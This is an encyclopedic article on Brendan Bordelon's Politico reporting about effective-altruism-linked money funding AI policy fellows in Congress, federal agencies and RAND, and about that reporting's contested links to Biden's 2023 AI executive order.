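# Brendan Bordelon's Politico reporting on AI safety funding and influence in Washington

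## Bordelon and the Washington debate over AI in 2023

Brendan Bordelon is an American journalist known for covering technology policy and lobbying in Washington. In October 2023 he began a series of articles for the political news organisation Politico about how money linked to effective altruism paid for people who worked on artificial intelligence policy. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and argument to decide how to do the most good, and part of it prioritises catastrophic risks from AI. The articles covered people in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The series came out while Congress and the White House were deciding what rules, if any, the newest AI systems needed.

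Bordelon came to the subject from general technology reporting. He had covered politics at National Review, technology and cybersecurity at Morning Consult, and then technology policy at National Journal for almost five years (Ahmed, 2022, *Bordelon to join Politico to anchor “Morning Tech” newsletter*). He started at Politico in January 2022, writing its Morning Tech newsletter. A year later, according to a staff memo that Talking Biz News published, his editors moved him to a new "Tech Influence" beat to cover the industry's influence on American politics and policy.

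Effective altruists were one of several subjects Bordelon covered, and corporate money was a routine one. The Benton Institute's *Brendan Bordelon*, a page of summaries of his work, includes a 2022 item reporting that four trade and advocacy groups for the big technology companies had spent roughly $2 million that year on Facebook advertisements against antitrust bills. Other Benton Institute summaries show that in 2024 he was writing about Mark Zuckerberg's dealings with congressional Republicans and about the Silicon Valley donors who wanted Lina Khan out of the Federal Trade Commission.

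Bordelon's articles were news reports rather than opinion columns. They traced who paid whom and where the money went, and quoted both critics and the people they criticised. The reporting still involved judgement about which funder to investigate, which critics to quote and how strong to make the headline. Politico's memo praised Bordelon for work that "smartly challenged the Washington consensus", so his editors clearly did not want just a neutral record of payments. Readers can check the series' facts about payments and jobs, but its inference that the payments led to influence is much harder to establish.

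### The articles

Politico had covered privately funded government staff before Bordelon took up the subject. In December 2022 his colleague Alex Thompson reported that Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was helping to fund dozens of jobs in the Biden administration. Within weeks Senator Chuck Grassley opened a review of the law behind those jobs, according to *Governing by Assignment* (Cui, Ho and colleagues, 2024), a Stanford study of temporary government staff.

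Bordelon's main articles on AI money and policy in late 2023 were these:

- 13 October: *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*
- 3 December: *Key Congress staffers in AI debate are funded by tech giants …*
- 15 December: *Think tank tied to tech billionaires played key role in Biden's AI order*
- 26 December: *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*
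- 30 December: *When Silicon Valley's AI warriors came to Washington*

He also published *The politics of Biden's vast new AI order* on 30 October, the day President Biden signed his executive order on AI. In 2024 he reported on the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, and on the AI industry's lobbyists.

### Effective altruism and Open Philanthropy

Effective altruism took shape around 2010 among philosophers and donors who wanted charity to go where each dollar would help most. Much of the money went to cheap health measures in poor countries, such as malaria nets. Some members argued that if the future could hold vastly more people than are alive now, even a small cut in the chance of extinction would outweigh almost any other good deed, and they thought advanced AI was one of the likelier causes of extinction. Press accounts tend not to distinguish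 this group from the rest of the movement. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* described effective altruists as people who broadly believe that badly managed AI could be apocalyptic. That description fits the wing that mattered in Washington but poorly represents the whole movement. By 2023 the movement was also burdened by its association with Sam Bankman-Fried, its most famous donor, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX had collapsed in November 2022.

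The largest funder in this field was Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025), a grantmaker funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It was funding technology policy work in Washington years before ChatGPT. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that it gave $97 million between 2019 and 2021 to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University. Open Philanthropy's *Technology Policy Fellowship* advertised fully funded placements, starting in 2022, in executive branch offices, congressional offices and think tanks. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, the nonprofit at the centre of Bordelon's first article, later ran fellowships of the same kind.

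Open Philanthropy and its main donor also had ties to two companies that any strict federal rule would bind. The foundation was an early backer of OpenAI, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I*. It granted OpenAI $30 million in 2017. OpenAI was a nonprofit at the time, so the grant gave the foundation no shares.

Anthropic is the more awkward case because Moskovitz stood to gain if the company prospered. He was a major investor in its first funding round, which raised $124 million in early 2021, and he still held the stake when Bordelon questioned Open Philanthropy in 2023. The Washington Examiner reported that he transferred it to his charity in 2025 to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. By then it had reportedly grown to about $500 million.

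### Existential risk, current harms and licensing

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic joined hundreds of researchers in signing a one-sentence statement that ranked extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Other researchers thought this was the wrong priority. That March, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two of their co-authors on a well-known paper about language models had responded to an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. They wanted regulators to address harm that people and companies were already doing with automated systems, such as biased decisions, loss of privacy and exploitation of workers.

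The two camps disagreed about evidence. A congressional committee can call victims of current harms as witnesses, while predictions of catastrophe have no such record behind them. Sceptics added that these predictions flatter the companies by making their products sound all-powerful. People who put existential risk first replied that there would be no second chance after such a catastrophe, so waiting for proof is itself a gamble. The two worries are compatible. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* (2026), a consumer group's study of AI lobbying, cites chatbots' links to suicide, biased systems and lost jobs, and calls the same technology potentially "extinction-inducing". But attention was limited, and an office with a single adviser on AI could support only so many bills, so it mattered who the adviser was.

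This difference of emphasis became a fight over licensing, which would require companies to get government permission to develop the most advanced AI models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed something like it to a Senate subcommittee in May 2023. Licensing appeals to people worried about extinction because it applies before a dangerous system is built and falls on the handful of companies rich enough to build one. It does very little for people worried about biased hiring tools, which may run on modest models that would never need a licence.

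Critics also expected the rule to help the biggest companies. Deborah Raji, a researcher who studies how to audit AI systems, argued that only some companies would be able to comply. A licensing regime "concentrates existing monopolies and entrenches them even further", she said. The quote appears in *Big Money AI Tech Network Has Tentacles Throughout Washington*, an account of Bordelon's first article published by the right-wing magazine The New American.

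The strength of this argument depends on which models would need a licence. If the rule covered only models that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, start-ups would lose little, because they could not have built one anyway. A low threshold would do the damage Raji described. Her argument also explains why Moskovitz's shares mattered to critics, since a person can sincerely fear AI and still own part of a company that a licence would shelter from competition. The prediction was still untested as of early 2026 because, by Public Citizen's account, Congress had not regulated AI in any meaningful way.

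### Why Congress borrows its experts

Congress once had its own technical advisers in the Office of Technology Assessment, which it created in 1972. The office produced about 750 reports over 23 years, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*. It cost $22 million a year when Congress abolished it in the 1990s, during Newt Gingrich's drive for smaller government. House offices also lost 3,040 staff positions between 1979 and 2015, according to a Brookings Institution figure cited in *Congress (Still) Fails to Enforce Ethics Rules for Fellows*, an investigation by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight.

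Travis Moore, a former House aide, founded TechCongress to place technologists in congressional offices. In his *Written Testimony before the Select Committee on the Modernization of Congress* (2021), Moore estimated that fewer than twenty of nearly 3,500 legislative staff had a background in technology. The figure is his own guess, and he runs a programme meant to fix the shortage. His account of his own experience in 2013 is harder to dismiss. While advising his boss, Representative Henry Waxman, on a cybersecurity bill, he needed someone to explain what it meant to anonymise data. He found nobody in Congress who could, so he asked a technology company's lobbyist.

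Fellows fill the gap cheaply because they typically work in an office for about a year while somebody else pays their salary. The practice began long before the AI debate, and the American Association for the Advancement of Science lists fellows going back to 1973. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, told Transformer that he sees privately funded technology fellowships as broadly positive. He also wondered why Congress relies on outsiders for brain power when it "can just hire it itself".

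Both chambers generally ban private money for official work. The House Ethics Committee's *Guidance on Intern, Volunteer, and Fellow Programs* (2022) traces the House rule to a 1970s commission, which concluded that no private party should pay for the House's business. Fellowships are allowed as an exception if they mainly educate the fellow and give special interests no undue advantage. The House Ethics Committee's *Volunteers, Interns, Fellows, and Detailees* (2022) gives the example of a scientist whose employer, a drug company, keeps paying her while she works on the Science Committee's staff. The committee may take her, but she may not work on legislation that would directly benefit the company.

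The Senate has a similar rule. The Senate Ethics Committee's *Prohibition of Unofficial Office Accounts* bars fellows paid mainly by a single company, individual or industry from working on issues related to that funder's interest. The system clearly covers foundations, since the committee's example of a fellow's sponsor is a foundation (Senate Ethics Committee 2021).

The Senate guidance does not settle what counts as a foundation's "interest", and much of the later dispute over Bordelon's reporting was about this question. Unlike a drug company, Open Philanthropy had no product or share price, although its main donor owned part of Anthropic. If "interest" means financial gain, few foundation-funded fellows have a conflict. If it also includes the policies a donor hopes to see, a fellow who works on AI with money from a donor worried about AI has a conflict from the first day, as do many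 scientists whose professional societies pay for their year in Congress.

Enforcement was weak. Senators must report the source and amount of a fellow's outside pay, but POGO found that about 14 percent of the 442 reports filed between April 2016 and July 2018 left out the source. Of 230 Senate placements that the science association listed for 2008 to 2018, only 30 percent had both required forms on file. When money passes through an intermediary, the form can list the intermediary alone. The House required no public report. POGO also places fellows in Congress, and publishes their stipends. In his 2021 testimony, Moore had asked for a public register of fellows that would give the original source of the money and "any pass-through entities", nearly the same information that Bordelon later looked for.

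### The Intergovernmental Personnel Act

Press accounts usually give a different legal basis for the fellowships, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970. As quoted by The New American, Bordelon's October article cited the law as the reason Horizon and similar groups may pay people who work "on Capitol Hill or in the federal government". The Washington Examiner later made the same claim, which is correct for federal agencies but appears to be wrong for congressional offices.

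The Act allows staff of universities, state and local governments and some nonprofits to work in a federal agency for up to two years, extendable by two more. Cui and colleagues explain that Congress meant it mainly to strengthen state and local government and opened it to nonprofits only in 1978. Agencies have since come to depend on it. In 2022, people on such assignments filled nearly one in eight full-time positions at the National Science Foundation. A nonprofit qualifies only if advice, research, education or similar services to governments or universities are among its principal functions. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Temporary Assignments Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA)* requires the host agency to certify this. Sometimes the government bears the cost of the assignment. When Benjamin Buchanan left Georgetown for the Biden White House, the university kept paying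 him and the government reimbursed it every month, the Washington Examiner found.

The difficulty for Congress is the definition of "Federal agency" in the U.S. Code's *Government Organization and Employees*. It covers executive agencies, military departments, the courts and several bodies that serve Congress, including the Library of Congress, the Congressional Budget Office and the defunct Office of Technology Assessment. It does not list the House, the Senate, their committees or their members' offices. The Office of Personnel Management may add "similar agencies" of the legislative branch, but the regulations in force in June 2026 add none, and a senator's office bears little resemblance to the Library of Congress. On this reading, the Act can cover a fellow at the Commerce Department, but a fellow in a senator's office serves under the Senate's own ethics rules.

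The error does not undermine Bordelon's broader point, since an outside organisation may lawfully pay a fellow in either place, but it does affect what the public can find out. An assignment under the Act requires a written agreement, which the agency must keep, and the Washington Examiner got its documents on Buchanan through a freedom of information request. Congress is exempt from the freedom of information law. The public could look for a supervisor's report on a Senate fellow, but could learn who paid a House fellow only by asking.

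## October 2023: the report on Horizon's fellows and the replies

On 13 October 2023 Bordelon reported that Open Philanthropy was paying, through Horizon, the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Washington. Other outlets retold the article within days, not always carefully. The New American put an Open Philanthropy grant to the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit behind the May statement on extinction, at $5.2 billion, evidently meaning $5.2 million. Lazzaro's newsletter for Fortune, *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (2023), describes Bordelon's article more reliably.

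According to Bordelon, the most striking placements were in the Senate. Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, was running an inquiry into how to regulate AI with three main partners, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young. Each of the three had a Horizon fellow working on AI or a closely related issue. Another fellow had come straight from OpenAI to work for Richard Blumenthal, who had recently proposed a licensing regime with Josh Hawley. Bordelon also found current or former fellows at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, on the House Science and Senate Commerce committees, and at think tanks including the RAND Corporation.

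A list that Open Philanthropy published in 2022, naming the 15 people in the first class and their hosts, supports the outline. Ten went to think tanks, three to federal agencies and two to the Senate. One of the Senate fellows, a former Nvidia engineer, joined Heinrich's office to work on technology, energy and the Senate AI Caucus. The other joined a Commerce subcommittee.

Lazzaro wrote that Open Philanthropy was "covertly" wielding influence, and a host on the left-wing online news show TYT (2023) said that Open Philanthropy was using Horizon to mask its ties to the fellows. Both claims went too far, because Open Philanthropy had put the fellows' names and career histories on its own website, and Bordelon learned about the OpenAI job from a biography on Horizon's site. Still, someone in a meeting with Heinrich's adviser would have had to look up who paid him.

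The headline's claim that the network was taking over Washington was also too strong for such a small group. But Congress had so few aides with a background in technology that four well-placed advisers could matter a good deal.

### How the fellowship works

Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder and executive director, had a doctorate in political science and had spent a few months as a contractor at OpenAI. He then helped launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology. While recruiting for it in 2019, he found that people who understood the technology rarely had policy experience and were risky to hire. He told The Chronicle of Philanthropy in November 2023 that the fellowship grew out of this problem.

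Fellows start with about ten weeks of part-time training, mostly online, in how policy gets made and how to write for policymakers. They then talk to possible hosts. If a fellow and a host choose each other, Horizon funds one or two years of full-time work, and they decide together what the fellow will work on. In 2023 most fellows earned $105,000 a year plus a health insurance stipend, and junior fellows earned $70,000. Zwetsloot said he kept pay near government levels because he wanted people who would stay in public service afterwards.

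Open Philanthropy provided almost $3 million for the 2022 class. Zwetsloot had no legal entity at first, so the foundation hosted the project and later gave Horizon grants to set up independently. Horizon spent $2.66 million in its first year as a separate nonprofit. By then, its supporters also included the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund and the Maurice Amado Foundation.

When Bordelon's article came out, the public could not tell how much Open Philanthropy had spent on the fellows since its initial grant. The Washington Examiner later reported that Good Ventures, another nonprofit run by Moskovitz and Tuna, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023. Zwetsloot was right that Horizon had several donors, but the couple's gift was more than four times what Horizon spent in its first year.

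### Conflict of interest

Tim Stretton, who directs congressional oversight work at the Project On Government Oversight, made the article's most direct accusation. As The New American quoted him, the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress", and "That is a conflict of interest." He argued that fellows should stay off issues where their funder has specific policy interests and should not draft laws that might benefit their backers.

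The description fits the fellows poorly. Only three of the 15 biographies in the 2022 class mention work for a big technology company (Nvidia, Google and Salesforce), and most of the others came from universities, nonprofits or government. A foundation provided the money. Stretton's principle is harder to answer, because Moskovitz owned part of Anthropic and Blumenthal's licensing plan would have applied to the company. But the principle is so broad that POGO's own fellows would violate it, since POGO also wants things from Congress.

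Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, replied that the two organisations were separate and that Open Philanthropy "did not play an active role in screening, training ...". The Daily Caller News Foundation reprinted his reply. Levine said Horizon's founders began as consultants to Open Philanthropy until they could set up their own organisation and pay the fellows directly. The 2022 list is consistent with this, but it calls the programme "our Technology Policy Fellowship" and its members "our fellows", so an office that took someone from the first class had good reason to think that person was an Open Philanthropy fellow.

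Zwetsloot told Bordelon that the fellowship was not for pursuing particular policy goals. He later described a written policy under which Horizon refuses money from donors who appear to want specific policy outcomes. The rule is sensible but hard to apply to Open Philanthropy, whose views on AI risk were public. If it expected good results from having more people like the fellows in government, it had no need to attach a condition to a grant. The Washington Examiner made a similar point in 2026 about another group that Open Philanthropy funded, saying that donors often back people who already agree with them, which gives rich donors' preferences more weight without anyone taking orders.

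Proving improper influence would require a case in which a fellow shaped a bill or regulation to serve the funder's interest against the host's wishes. The accounts of Bordelon's article describe jobs and payments, but no such case.

The closest thing to evidence that a fellow had influenced policy came two years later, when the Washington Examiner looked at limits on selling advanced chips to China, which many effective altruists favour. Horizon's website said that one fellow on the House Foreign Affairs Committee had done work "supporting export controls". Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, had hosted another fellow and then introduced a bill to give American buyers priority for top chips. His office did not answer when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped to shape it. But many national security hawks want such controls for their own reasons, so Banks may well have written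 the same bill without a fellow.

The job history of Blumenthal's fellow would have been a problem whoever paid him. Zwetsloot replied that former employees of AI companies do not necessarily support those companies, and that some are quite critical. That is true, but a senator hiring a former employee should also ask whether he still owns shares in the company.

### Attention to current harms

Bordelon wrote that critics feared the network would divert Congress from "more immediate rules that would tie the hands of tech firms". One of them, Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who had worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, complained of a push to make long-term risk the only thing anyone should care about. He mocked it as "Terminator, blah blah blah" and asked how likely the predicted disasters were and what the predictions were based on. Deborah Raji called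 Open Philanthropy's picture of AI "almost like a caricature of the reality that we're experiencing" and wanted policymakers to work on privacy, misinformation and copyright.

Zwetsloot replied that Horizon does not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risk and that its fellows disagree about it. The 2022 class partly supports him. One fellow went to the Center for Democracy and Technology to work on equity in the technology that governments use, and another had worked on bias in AI at the Census Bureau. But three others had worked at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, the Center on Long-Term Risk or Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. These organisations are small, so three fellows out of 15 is far more than chance would produce. Horizon may not have screened for such beliefs, but its programme plainly attracted people from those circles. A third of the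 class worked on biosecurity, which is another of the movement's priorities but was also a practical concern two years after the start of a pandemic. One of these fellows had helped run the health department's programme of free home Covid tests.

None of this shows whether the fellows crowded out other work. They may have taken up time that a senator's office would otherwise have spent on, say, biased hiring software. Or the office may have had nobody working on AI, in which case a fellow helped it do more on every part of the subject. Travis Moore's story about turning to a lobbyist for a definition suggests that the second situation was common. Finding out would require comparing what these offices worked on before and after their fellows arrived, and neither Bordelon's critics nor his defenders offered that comparison.

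### Licensing and the leading companies

Raji objected to licensing because only a few companies could comply, so the rule would entrench them. Levine argued the opposite in a written reply. He said rules aimed at the most advanced models would put "unique hurdles and costs" on companies that already have vast resources, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Start-ups and independent researchers would gain an advantage, he argued, because they build less dangerous systems and would not need to comply.

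Bordelon then wrote that many AI experts disagreed. Venkatasubramanian told him that any limit on who may work on "risky" AI would give today's leaders an advantage. He summed up the message to lawmakers from groups aligned with Open Philanthropy as "You should be scared out of your mind, and only I can help you."

Levine and his critics were talking about different competitors. A small firm that sells a medical chatbot built on a modest model would escape the rule and its costs, but a firm trying to overtake OpenAI would not. Anthropic was such a firm in early 2021, when it had just raised its first money and had no product. If a licensing regime had already existed, Anthropic would have needed the government's permission to become what it is now. Levine's answer therefore holds for most start-ups but not for the few that could threaten the leaders, and those few matter most to an argument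 about monopoly.

There is some evidence on whether the leading companies would use regulation this way. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues reported on 17 interviews with AI policy experts from January and February 2024 about regulatory capture, which they define as industry influence that produces policy against the public interest. Most of the experts did not think American AI policy had been captured. When they described what capture might look like, the majority worried about weak rules or none, rather than strict rules that shut out newcomers.

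This counts somewhat against Raji's prediction, but it is a small set of opinions, and the lead author was a fellow at RAND, one of the think tanks that hosted Horizon fellows. The same interviews also partly support the network's critics in Bordelon's reporting. Experts named agenda-setting in 15 of the 17 interviews, more often than any other way that industry influences policy. Even if a company never gets a licensing law, it can gain from a debate about distant catastrophe if that debate takes up time that would otherwise go to stricter rules on its current products.

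### How effective altruists took it

Effective altruists disagreed about the article on the movement's public discussion forum. One commenter said that Politico had a history of covering effective altruism in bad faith and had held the movement's critics to a lower standard than its defenders. Others pointed to particular passages. They said that the article left Venkatasubramanian's questions about the evidence for catastrophe unanswered, although effective altruists had written about them at great length, and that Bordelon had countered Levine's argument about costs only with a statement that experts disagreed.

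Another commenter called the conflict-of-interest question "a very reasonable thing to say", given Open Philanthropy's investments and its personal ties to the companies. The same person guessed, with about 70 percent confidence, that Horizon would not look unusually risky compared with the usual ways corporations and foundations court Congress. Someone else told the others to stop complaining about journalists and explain themselves better to the public.

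The complaint about uneven standards has some merit, since the article included Venkatasubramanian's questions without mentioning that anyone had tried to answer them. But Bordelon printed replies from both Levine and Zwetsloot, and the people who objected to his tone did not dispute his account of who was paying whom. In a later thread, a member who had compiled a list of Bordelon's articles wrote that Bordelon seemed no harsher on effective altruists than on other lobbies, and predicted that he would soon move on to another lobby.

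### The technology companies' fellows

By then Bordelon had already reported, on 3 December 2023, that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were giving substantial support to a new "rapid response cohort" of AI fellows in Congress. The American Association for the Advancement of Science ran the programme and named the companies itself. Bordelon presented these fellows as an addition to those Open Philanthropy funded, and as another example of outside money in technology policy.

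The article makes it difficult to argue that Bordelon had singled out effective altruists. If anything, the companies' programme raised a clearer ethical problem, because the Senate's rules restrict fellows whose pay comes mainly from one industry. How far the restriction applied would depend on how much of the money came from the companies themselves. The two programmes were also not entirely separate, since Horizon has given $150,000 to the science association and $240,000 to TechCongress, according to Impala's *HORIZON INSTITUTE FOR PUBLIC SERVICE*, a page of grant records.

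The complaint that Bordelon's coverage was out of proportion is easier to defend. Four of his five main articles in late 2023 were about money linked to effective altruism. Lazzaro noted that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, on all subjects. Open Philanthropy spent about $3 million on that year's fellows. The fellowships may still have been the better story, because lobbyists have to register and report their spending, and they don't work inside senators' offices.

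### Horizon in 2025 and 2026

Horizon kept growing after the article. By mid-2025 it had more than 85 current and former fellows, according to *2026 Horizon Fellowship*, an advertisement on the effective altruism movement's website. The Washington Examiner counted placements with nine Republican and six Democratic congressional offices, as well as at the White House and the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. More of the congressional placements were with Republicans, although the Daily Caller News Foundation had called Open Philanthropy "left-wing". A source close to Horizon told the Washington Examiner that fellows held a wide range of views, and some had published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI.

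Horizon's expenses reached about $5.2 million in the latest year on record, up from $4.2 million the year before, according to Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which draws on tax filings. Fellows now earn $113,000 a year and junior fellows $75,000. Rutgers advertised a later round to its students, with a deadline of 30 August, open to people who could start full-time work by August 2027.

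Horizon's funding has become harder to trace. Horizon says that it takes no money from companies or governments, according to a profile by fundsforNGOs. In 2024 it received $7.5 million from the National Philanthropic Trust and $3.4 million from Vanguard Charitable, according to Grantable. Both distribute money from accounts they manage for individual donors, and the public filings do not name the donors behind these gifts. The money may have come from people with no connection to Moskovitz, or from one person with strong views on AI, and a senator who takes a fellow cannot tell from the filings.

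Horizon's supporters point to its fellows' later careers. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a recommendation to donors written when Horizon had placed just over 50 people, found that everyone who had finished the fellowship had stayed in policy or public service. The evaluators relied heavily on interviews with fellows and thought it too early to judge the effect on careers. Zwetsloot sees keeping fellows in this work as the point of the programme, but to a critic like Stretton it means that people chosen by a donor can stay in policy jobs after the donor's funding ends.

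Todd Young, one of the senators in Bordelon's article, has since introduced the U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) with Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington state. It would require inspectors general to report each year how many temporary fellows their agencies use to carry out the Act, what the fellows do and who pays them. The government has no such record now. In 2022, its auditors warned that the personnel office lacked complete data on assignments under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. Axios' *Scoop* (2024) mentioned this gap when Senator Ted Cruz asked four agencies about their AI fellows. Young's bill does not cover Congress, so it would not apply to a fellow in his own office.

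## December 2023: RAND, the executive order and effective altruists in Washington

On 15 December, twelve days after his report on the technology companies' fellows in Congress, Bordelon reported that researchers at the RAND Corporation had played a key part in President Biden's executive order on AI, and that RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year. RAND is a nonprofit research organisation that has worked on national security for 75 years. It runs four research centres for the US government, three of them for the Defense Department.

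The article centred on Jason Matheny, RAND's chief executive, and Jeff Alstott, a senior information scientist there. According to VentureBeat's *The widening web of effective altruism in AI security*, Bordelon called both men "well-known effective altruists". They had worked together in the Biden White House before joining RAND in 2022. Earlier, Matheny had been the founding director of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which depended almost entirely on Open Philanthropy for funding. He also sat on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a five-member body that chooses part of the company's board and will eventually choose most of it. Anthropic describes the trust's members as financially disinterested, so any conflict he had there would have involved his loyalties rather than his finances.

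Accounts of what RAND did for the White House differ. Senator Ted Cruz summarised Bordelon's findings in a letter to Matheny, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024). According to Cruz, Matheny acknowledged days before Biden signed the order that RAND had helped draft it, and Alstott and others at RAND had supplied "substantial" written drafts, mainly for section 4, which deals with safety and security. A RAND spokesperson described the work more modestly, as initial recommendations for some provisions. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023) went further than either account, reporting that RAND drafted the final documents.

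In 2025 RAND told Fox News that Matheny himself had "no role" in crafting the order, and that its researchers had provided "technical expertise and analysis" when policymakers asked for it. The statement appears in a repost of the story, *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force*. It is consistent with Matheny's earlier acknowledgement if he left the work to his staff, but "technical expertise" understates providing written drafts of a presidential order.

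### What the order required

Most of the White House's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023) instructs federal agencies on subjects that include discrimination, workers' rights and privacy. In Section 4.2, Biden used the Defense Production Act to make companies developing "dual-use foundation models" report to the government. The order defines these as broadly applicable models, with at least tens of billions of parameters, that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health. Its examples of such tasks are helping non-experts make weapons such as biological ones, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.

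Developers had to report their training plans, who held the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) and how the weights were protected. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for harmful behaviour. Until the Commerce Department wrote its own definition, the rules covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second had to report their location and total computing power. A cluster of that size would take about twelve days at full capacity to perform 10^26 operations.

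A company that filed its reports could train and release a model without the government's approval, so none of this amounted to licensing. The general threshold of 10^26 operations was also high. A few weeks before Biden signed the order, Alstott had told a Senate subcommittee that this was several times more than anyone had used to make an AI system.

Alstott gave that testimony, *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (2023), on 19 September. It contained six proposals. Cruz later wrote that the order captured all six, but the public texts of the testimony and the order match less closely than that.

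| Alstott's proposal | The order |
|---|---|
| Owners of large clusters report them, secure them and check who is using them | Owners report them; planned customer checks cover foreign users of cloud services |
| Developers of models above 10^26 operations keep them secure | Developers above the same threshold report how they secure them |
| Independent assessors review models before training and release, and unsafe models can be held back | Developers report their test results; section 4.2 gives no power to hold a model back |
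| A safe harbour lets companies and agencies share safety problems | Section 4.2 has no safe harbour |
| Gene synthesis companies must know their customers | A government framework encourages customer screening |
| Companies must screen synthesised genetic material for pathogens | The framework encourages screening, and federally funded researchers must buy from companies that follow it |

The order covered most of Alstott's subjects and used one of his numbers, but it generally requested information or encouraged good practice where he wanted a requirement. His most demanding idea, a review that could stop a release, did not become policy. The White House may have disagreed with him, or it may have lacked the legal power to go further without Congress. The shared figure of 10^26 is the best evidence in the text that RAND's advice reached the order, but it isn't proof, because officials could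 have chosen the number first and Alstott could have heard it from them.

President Trump revoked Biden's order on the first day of his second term, in January 2025, and replaced it three days later with one on "removing barriers" to American AI, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. In 2026, after an uproar over Anthropic's Mythos model, his administration partly reversed course and embraced government evaluation of the most advanced systems. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, called this a "180" in Fortune's *Trump administration embraces AI oversight policies it once rejected* (2026). On 2 June Trump signed a new order that tells agencies to evaluate advanced cyber capabilities and share information about vulnerabilities, according to Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*. Because his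 administration came to want some of the information Biden's order had sought, on grounds of national security, it is harder to argue that only effective altruists would have asked for it.

### From the grants to the order

Bordelon's reporting suggested a connection between Moskovitz's fortune and the text of a presidential order, and much of that connection is on public record. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2023) lists a gift of $10.5 million to RAND in October 2023, to be spent at Matheny's discretion. He divided it among a technology policy training programme, RAND's graduate school, a new centre for China studies and a fund for research useful to policymakers. DailyAI's *Congress concerned about RAND's influence on AI safety body* (2023) put the year's total at $15.5 million, which included an earlier gift in April. The jobs Matheny and Alstott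 held are also public, and RAND has confirmed that it advised the White House.

RAND's advice probably shaped some of section 4, given the reported drafts and the overlap with Alstott's testimony, but other people were pressing for similar measures. Sella Nevo, who runs a small RAND centre on biological threats and emerging technology, told VentureBeat that the rules on protecting model weights came from voluntary commitments the White House had announced months before his team's report on the subject. He said neither he nor his centre was directly involved in the order or knew of it, although their work may have indirectly influenced parts unrelated to security. Nevo's denial does not cover Alstott, who co-wrote the report with him.

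The claim that Open Philanthropy's money changed RAND's advice is an inference, and the dates are evidence against it. Matheny testified to senators on 8 March 2023, before the April gift. In that testimony, *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI* (2023), he urged them to consider tracking where high-performance AI hardware goes and what people use it for, asked for more spending on biosecurity, and suggested that the government consider a regulatory framework for AI. The October gift came in the month Biden signed the order, too late to have paid for most of the work on it.

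Matheny's connection to the funder was much older than the 2023 gifts, so the March testimony cannot show what he would have thought without that connection. Still, it is more likely that Open Philanthropy gave money to someone whose opinions it already knew. When it explained another $2.5 million grant to RAND in *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research (2024)*, it said it had been "impressed with Matheny's past work" at the Georgetown centre, in the White House and at the intelligence agencies' research arm. Good Ventures gave a further $2.5 million in May 2025.

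As with Horizon's fellows, the money could still matter without changing anyone's mind. Measuring its effect would require knowing what RAND could have offered the White House without the gifts, and which other experts the White House would then have called.

The claim that the order served companies close to Open Philanthropy is even weaker. The reporting rules applied to Anthropic and OpenAI, the companies they supposedly favoured. The rules may have burdened those two less than they would burden a rival, because both already worried about theft. Anthropic's security chief told VentureBeat that protecting the weights of its Claude model was his top priority. But having to describe security measures is a small burden for any company that can afford 10^26 operations.

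Liberty Nation, a right-leaning site whose account wrongly calls RAND a tech company, quotes an AI researcher who told Bordelon that RAND had gone beyond a "technical assistance operation" to an "influence operation". On this view, a think tank may help an administration write down its own priorities, but RAND had itself proposed ideas as the "initial recommender for key provisions".

RAND's spokesperson, Jeffrey Hiday, more or less conceded the point about initial recommendations but disputed that there was anything wrong with them. He said RAND existed to do research on important topics and share it with policymakers. Nevo complained of the article's "conspiratorial tone" and said of advising policymakers, "It is literally what we do." They have a good case. Think tanks across the political spectrum propose policies that nobody in government has thought of, and if that made an organisation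 an influence operation, most think tanks in Washington would qualify. Alstott had also made his proposals in an open hearing.

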